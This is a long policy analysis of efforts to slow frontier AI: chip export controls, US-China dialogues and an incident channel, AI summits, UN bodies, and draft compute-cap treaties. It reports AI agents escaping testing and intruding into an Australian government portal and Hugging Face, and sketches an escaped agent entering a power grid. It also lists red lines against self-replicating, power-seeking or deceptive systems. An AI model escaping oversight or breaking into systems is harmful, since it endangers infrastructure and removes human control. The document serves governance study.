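Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplies a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of its frontier compute, which can be used to train the most advanced models. It calculates that each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would delay growth in China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five to six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because distillation and theft would still help Chinese companies.

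These figures are uncertain. About a week earlier, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the rented share at two-fifths. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend content such as videos, and does not clearly cover Chinese companies that rent inside the United States. Officials will decide on licences case by case, without published criteria.

Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese AI development. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a source who said it could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November to 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has said training of its models will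 slow. Companies that want the controls relaxed have a reason to stress such damage, but they also have a reason to play it down to reassure investors.

### Theft and the bills in Congress

Theft could undo all this at once, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model without training anything. A model held back from release would be especially worth stealing. Limits on compute would still restrict how many copies the thief could run. Companies are mostly responsible for protecting their own weights, which is one reason Anthropic gave for delaying its next model. The November rule removed an earlier control on exporting weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, but the government had already said it would not enforce the regulation containing that control.

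A handful of bills in Congress would tighten the chip controls further, according to Mint. The Chip Security Act, proposed in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Remote Access Security Act, proposed the same year, would state in law that export controls cover computing rented remotely. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had voluntarily begun tracking its chips' location. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

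Anthropic, which would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, claims that action against both smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to the 13 months that compute alone should provide. The higher figure would require a much larger compute advantage.

### How the controls could fail

Export controls don't always keep chips from Chinese firms. Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk cites the company as evidence that chips reach Chinese firms through intermediaries. But enforcement can work. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure.

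Export controls may also push China to become self-sufficient. To support Chinese chipmakers, Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200, even though Washington allows them to have it. Alibaba plans to train more of its models on its own chips. Lin quotes analysts who think Huawei's chips may partly fill the gap by 2027, but Huawei had Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Controls could provide extra time when it matters most if the most dangerous stage of AI development comes within a few years, but if that stage is 15 years away, they may have helped to create a rival that no longer needs American chips.

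Blocking distillation carries a similar risk. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, he thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to go further. If Chinese companies had to do more of their own research, they would fall further behind at first but might later be better able to take the lead.

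Controls could also make an agreement harder to reach if China's government sees them as an attempt to keep the country weak. Extra hostility could cancel out the safety gained from a longer lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. ChinaTalk's analysis does not cover this because it is about whether the United States could slow down without an agreement.

The largest uncertainty is whether past gaps can predict future ones. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones from how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. The second figure, which is a forecast, is the relevant one for a slowdown. Chinese developers have been cautious in their forecasts. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen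 models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

Recursive self-improvement could make all these forecasts wrong. American developers might accept limits on using AI for research while a Chinese developer does not. If automation let the Chinese developer make three months of progress every month while the Americans made one, it would close a gap of six and a half months in just over three months. A shortage of chips would slow it down, since automated researchers run on chips and need more for their experiments. But the United States would still have only weeks to notice and respond, so a slowdown that limits automated research needs good intelligence about Chinese laboratories as well as chip controls.

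## Talks between the United States and China

Without an agreement, a government that slows its own AI companies depends on spies to learn whether its rival is slowing too. Talks could give it better information. Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI accidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions, but they have not agreed to slow AI development.

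### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing | A promise of talks between the governments |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
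| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to the United States, a person must take part in major military operations |

The Geneva talks covered technological risks and global governance. China objected there to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese state radio report in 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI. More than two years passed before the next official dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds that gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing.

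The Lima statement was narrow, and neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But both put their Lima commitment in writing, which they have not done with the broader commitment from Shenzhen.

Trump's visit to Beijing restarted the process. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted something more limited, a "protocol" of best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

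Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York on 20 September. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent then wanted to define shared protocols for three threats: agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons held by non-state actors. Later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

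Progress after that was slow. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had agreed in September to establish the channel, but after the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as something they had agreed in principle to explore.

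Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting for December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Sources quoted by Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, said the United States had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for that meeting. Discussion of chip controls and of the two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, would leave less time for AI. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks China's priority is to prevent further export controls.

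### How a warning could prevent retaliation

An incident channel is a direct line that two governments use to warn each other of serious AI accidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company and enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to computers in the United States. A deliberate American attack would look the same, and officials in Beijing may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate.

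The researcher Christopher LaRoche described a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more reason to.

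The value of a warning depends on how easily an attacker could fake it. Suppose officials in Beijing initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect Washington to send a warning after nine out of ten accidents.

| Chance that an attacker would send the same warning | Chance of an attack if a warning comes | Chance of an attack if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
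| 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

A warning from Washington about an AI agent doesn't help Beijing rule out an attack if an attacker would be just as willing to send it. Washington can make the warning harder to fake by including details that Chinese engineers can check, such as the internet addresses the agent is using and the minute when the company will shut it down. An attacker could give those details only by exposing or ending the attack.

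The last column shows a drawback of the channel. Once governments expect warnings, they may take silence as a sign of an attack, even if the other government doesn't know what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, the company took about a week after the attack ended to find that its agents had probably been responsible. Incident reports under California's law would usually come too late, and they go to the state. For the channel to work within hours, companies in both countries would have to report incidents to their national governments almost immediately. The government under attack should also be able to ask first, since it may notice the intrusion before the company responsible does.

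### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have published only a sentence or so each about the channel. They still need to settle several things:

- What counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A broad definition could bury urgent warnings among minor ones, while a narrow one might leave out an escaped agent that has not yet done any damage.
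- Who answers. Wu also asks who will be at each end. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between technical staff on duty at all hours might work better than one that needs a minister's permission.
- What a warning has to contain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Companies will not want to reveal how their models work, but a warning without checkable details would reassure nobody.
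- How to keep the line open during other disputes. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The governments don't need to settle all of this before they start. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East war of 1967, but they agreed only in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The hotline, however, linked leaders who usually knew there was a crisis. The first people to notice an AI accident may be engineers at a private company, so the new channel needs rules for passing on information sooner after it opens than the hotline did.

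### Two accounts of the same agreements

The American and Chinese governments describe their agreements differently. The table is based on the September texts, as reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and on statements about the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
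|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Human control | A person must take part in major military operations | AI must always remain under human control |

The difference in names is mostly harmless. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China valued the American position and respected its wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. A definition of "incident" would still have to make clear that the channel covers today's agents as well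 as superintelligence in the stricter sense researchers use.

The US and Chinese accounts of human control are harder to reconcile. Bessent announced the military commitment in a television interview on 20 November, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. In China's account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for joint efforts to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military operations.

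Bessent also described the commitment in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would cover every target that an AI system picks, while the second might require only that a general approve the operation at the start. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises this question and notes that the American administration has not explained how much human involvement is enough.

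Even the stricter version could achieve little in practice. An officer who approves 180 targets an hour takes part in every decision but has only 20 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Each side therefore has a reason to automate if it suspects the other is automating, and neither can easily tell whether a person made the other's decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

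If both sides kept the commitment, it would remove one military reason to hurry. But it would restrict only how armies use AI, so companies could keep building more capable models at the same speed. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

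None of the published agreements limits training, compute or the use of AI to build better AI. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing before release comes closest to pacing. It would help both countries judge the danger but would not require either to delay a model.

Trump has said he does not want to slow AI development. After the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, but added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

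Xi has consistently asked for more cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards in a July speech in Shanghai. At the White House, he said the two countries should use each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi-Trump Talks* (2026). But his appeals do not amount to an offer to slow down, and China's foreign ministry described the American executives' September appeals for pacing as fearmongering.

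China has a good reason to be wary of those appeals. Amodei would keep the chip controls during a slowdown, and even an equal slowdown would favor the country in front. If China is six and a half months behind and both countries then progress at half speed, China will need 13 months to reach today's American level. A Chinese government that expected AI to bring great power would want something in return for that delay, most obviously chips. But American advocates of a slowdown would find it hard to agree to that, because they rely on the chip controls to protect the US lead.

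Each side also takes the other's interest in talks as evidence of weakness. Trump told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, Al Bayan reports. In July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). A leader who offered to slow down first would therefore seem to confirm the other side's claim.

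Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow discussions about AI. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Both judgements are plausible, because a president who believes his country is ahead may see little risk in talking but has little reason to give up the lead.

The phrase "human control" could still be a starting point. Full recursive self-improvement is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, and Bessent has said he wants human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". A joint statement that people must approve each step when AI builds its successors would hold both governments to what they have already said. It would slow development only if approval took time and each country could check that the other was requiring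 it.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting while official talks lapsed. Such meetings let people test ideas without committing their governments.

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum. Its participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Its first four meetings each produced a joint statement:

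| Meeting | Main request |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements to prepare for AI emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers and red lines that others can verify |

The Beijing statement comes closest to pacing AI development. Its signatories agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also wanted to rule out systems that seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers. In Venice they proposed that national safety authorities report incidents to each other and agree in advance on danger signs and emergency plans.

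Officials later adopted some similar ideas. The 2026 incident channel is a small part of what the scientists proposed in Venice, and Bessent's list of threats overlaps with the Beijing red lines. However, neither government appears to have credited the scientists publicly, and OpenAI's incidents that summer would have given officials the same ideas. The evidence of influence is somewhat stronger in China, where Xue and Yao have access to senior officials, than in the United States, where most participants are academics with no role in the Trump administration.

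Brookings and the centre at Tsinghua University where Xiao Qian is deputy director have run another dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. Its members include retired officers and diplomats. They had discussed military AI for five years when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons, so they may have helped to prepare it, though that is hard to prove. They have also compiled a glossary of AI terms in both languages, a modest step that could help officials who cannot yet define an "incident".

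Companies have also held private talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with their governments' knowledge. Those meetings took place months before the official talks in the same city.

Chinese participants in all these dialogues need their government's tolerance, so critics can reasonably doubt that they speak freely. The same dependence makes them useful messengers, because officials in Beijing are more likely to listen to people they trust. But no scientist can assure either government that its rival's laboratories have slowed down. Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. For AI, the first such arrangement would be a staffed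 hotline.

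## AI summits and the United Nations

Most countries have no frontier developer and no part in the talks between the United States and China, but an escaped AI agent could get into their computers as easily as anyone else's. Since 2023 their governments have raised such worries at the United Nations and at a series of AI summits, each with a different host. None of these meetings has limited AI development. The closest they have come is a set of promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024.

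### Four summits

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | A central subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Plans for shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Signed | Almost none |
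| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | None |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions frontier AI in six of its ten paragraphs. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised research and cooperation, but no country committed to any restrictions. The more practical work took place in a smaller meeting on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments and the EU, without China, met the leading AI companies to discuss working together. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at about the same time. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

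In Seoul, ministers agreed for the first time to work out shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names two such abilities: helping non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The governments planned to develop proposals and discuss them before the next summit, in Paris.

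The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the reliability of information. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Their reasons were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

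Judging by the texts, the summits' turn away from frontier risks came in Paris and was completed in New Delhi. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead groups Paris with the earlier summits on frontier risks and places the change in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers skills, access, energy, science and economic growth, with two short paragraphs on secure and trusted AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk". Cuba, Iran, Russia and the United States endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

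The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have signed the same summit text on severe risks only once, at Bletchley Park, and that text contained no definite commitments for either country. China did not sign the more specific Seoul statement. The United States resumed signing in New Delhi, but by then the summit texts no longer covered severe risks.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

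The Seoul company commitments went further than anything the governments signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu were among the sixteen companies, and others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what a company has to do:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
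2. Define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below them.

If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company has decided that it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It then trains a model that can do this, and finds that users can easily get round every filter it tries. The company must withhold the model and stop training it, even if it hopes to find a better filter later. The White House accord of 2026 contains no such duty.

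However, the company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody can overrule it. It may also change its approach if it explains why in public. The commitments require thresholds to be specific enough that somebody could assess whether a model has crossed them.

The duty to stop makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. OpenAI later added such an exception to its own policy, in April 2025, as did Anthropic in February 2026. They could argue that the Seoul text lets a company's approach evolve. That is a generous reading, because the duty would then stop applying whenever competition made it hard to follow, which is when it is most needed.

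### How well they kept the promises

The companies' promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit was the easiest to check because it had a deadline. About ten of the sixteen companies had published one when the summit opened on 10 February 2025. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among those that had not. xAI published only a draft and promised a finished version within three months, but did not produce it until August.

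Among the frameworks that did appear, every one covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) set capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and committed the company to testing for them. The companies also promised tighter security against theft as their models became more dangerous.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks in 2025 on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The standard is demanding, and a framework could do badly on it and still satisfy the much less detailed Seoul text. A stronger criticism of the companies is that most had left out precautions that at least one competitor had already accepted. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

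Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 tested the promise of transparency. The company released the model without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. They could make the accusation only because they had a public text to cite, but it came five months after the release, and Google did not visibly lose any customers over it.

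No company appears to have cited the Seoul commitments as its reason for stopping a model. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with them, though the company would probably have done the same under its own rules. Seoul's main achievement was getting companies without a framework to write one, and laws in California and New York then gave such frameworks legal force. Yoshua Bengio said at the time that voluntary commitments would "obviously" need regulation as well, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

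### Summits as trade fairs

Money is one explanation for the change of subject. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges at New Delhi, while Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gives $200 billion in her headline. As investment grew, companies promised less on safety. In New Delhi, developers undertook to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which are useful commitments but could not delay a model.

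A summit host that wants data centres needs the goodwill of the companies whose behaviour the summit is meant to discuss. If it presses for strict commitments and the next host does not, the companies may invest in the next host's country instead. Governments are then in much the same position as the companies, since each might prefer that all governments insisted on safety but none wants to do so alone.

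Money is only part of the explanation. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration would probably have rejected a text on severe risks wherever it was written. India also had its own reason to talk about access, since a government whose citizens have little computing power may worry more about being left out of AI than about AI moving too fast. And companies often time announcements they would have made anyway to coincide with a summit. Still, a Geneva summit would lose little by scheduling its investment announcements for a different week, and the host would be freer to ask what became of the thresholds.

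### The UN's panel and dialogue

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five speeches in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Assembly had created two bodies on AI in August 2025.

The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report. The reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel can describe the danger of a race but cannot recommend a pause. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

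The panel can also publish short briefs between its reports. In September it published one on the Hugging Face attack, about two months after the event, which is quick for the UN. OpenAI, METR and Redwood had already published their own accounts in August. The panel can tell governments which evidence to trust, but because it has no power to inspect laboratories, it will seldom be the first to publish evidence about what happens inside a company.

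The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings all UN members together with companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's annual AI for Good conference, and the next for New York in 2027. Participants can compare national rules and discuss the panel's findings. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and the Assembly excluded military AI from its remit.

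### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council is potentially the most powerful forum because it can bind every UN member. It had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, but the session France called for 23 September 2026 was the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Altman, Amodei, Bengio (now co-chair of the UN panel) and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. In New York the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read private files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

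The speakers asked for different things:

- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluation and common tests.
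- Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common reporting system. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI.
- Delangue wanted stronger rules on disclosing incidents, but he warned against decisions based on fear and defended open-source models as a check on concentrated power.

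Licensing is the only one of these measures that could directly slow a developer, since an authority could refuse the licence. According to the Arabic news site elbalad.news, Bengio also told the Council that the race results from the companies' decisions, not a law of nature, and that everyone loses it. He is right that somebody decides to release each model, but in the strict prisoner's dilemma, telling companies they have a choice gives them no reason to choose differently.

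Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each technology it releases is safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Seven months earlier, the company had dropped its written promise to pause. The new promise applies to releases, and Anthropic decides how much it needs to slow down.

The United States rejected the more ambitious proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and accused unnamed powers of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council, as do Russia,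 France and Britain, so the Council can slow AI development only if Washington and Beijing both agree.

Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons has the best chance of adoption. In 2004 the Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A new resolution could require states to make AI developers test for such misuse, and it would not deprive any government of a military advantage it openly seeks. It would raise the lowest standards but do little to slow AI development. Britain will have another opportunity to press for more in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that AI would be central to that presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

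### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. It proposed WAICO in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system and lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the members.

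The agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims come with no limits on training or release. Of the founders that news reports name, only China has companies near the frontier, and Beijing could restrain those without an international body. For the other founders, the more immediate attraction is access to technology and skills. At the conference where he announced WAICO, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

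WAICO could still affect the race indirectly, through its choice of tests. If its members adopted Chinese testing methods while American allies used others, neither side would readily accept the other's results, and an agreement between them would be harder to check. If WAICO adopted tests that the UN panel also recognised, Chinese developers could have a respectable reason to accept outside scrutiny.

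### What meetings can do about racing

Shared evidence is the most useful thing these bodies can supply. Suppose five governments would each restrain their developers if they put the chance of a disaster above 10%, and their estimates are 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 20%. The two with estimates below 10% would carry on, and the other three might then feel they had to follow. If a trusted panel persuaded all five to accept the average, 12%, they would all hold back. If the average were 9%, they would all go ahead, so better evidence slows a race only where the danger is actually high. People also have to believe the evidence, and the American vote against the panel is a bad sign.

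Repeated contact can also help. Suppose two companies get 3 each if both wait and 2 each if both release, while one that releases alone gets 4. Each waits until the other releases, then releases in every later round. Let *q* be the chance, after each round, that they will face the same choice again.

- Always waiting is worth 3 + 3*q* + 3*q*² + …, or 3/(1 − *q*).
- Releasing now is worth 4 and then 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*).

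Waiting is better if *q* is above one half. A yearly summit gives each side a regular occasion to show what it did and to ask about the other, though it does not change *q*. This works as long as companies expect to keep meeting as rivals. A company that thinks its next model will win the race for good has a *q* near zero and no reason to care what others at the next summit think of it.

Reputational pressure is weaker. Google answered its critics and xAI eventually finished its framework, but only after both had released the models in question. Governments that break a summit declaration risk even less, because the declarations commit them to so little.

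None of the summits can enforce anything. The Security Council could, but it needs the consent of the states that are racing to build advanced AI. Defenders of the summits reply that other countries have a right to be heard. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). People everywhere would bear the consequences of a disaster, and a rule that two governments imposed on the rest would be easier to resent and evade.

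Some of those countries also have leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Both signed at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in New Delhi. Their help would make a rule on compute much easier to apply. However, Taiwan, whose factories make most of the leading AI chips, is not a UN member and signed none of the four texts. Broad membership may be most useful for preparing the definitions, tests and incident reports that a smaller agreement would need. Asking 90 governments to negotiate the actual limits is more likely to produce another declaration like the one signed in New Delhi.

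## Draft international agreements to cap or halt development

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition but did not include a draft treaty. A few researchers outside government have tried to write one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. Two later drafts are much more detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would keep new models far below today's frontier until experts know how to build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue under joint supervision, pause it when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it five years later.

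### MIRI's agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race as a coordination problem: nobody gains from machines that go rogue, but everyone gains from AI that stops short of that. The draft has fifteen articles, and its main provisions cover four subjects:

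- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring.
- **Chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s has to move to a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
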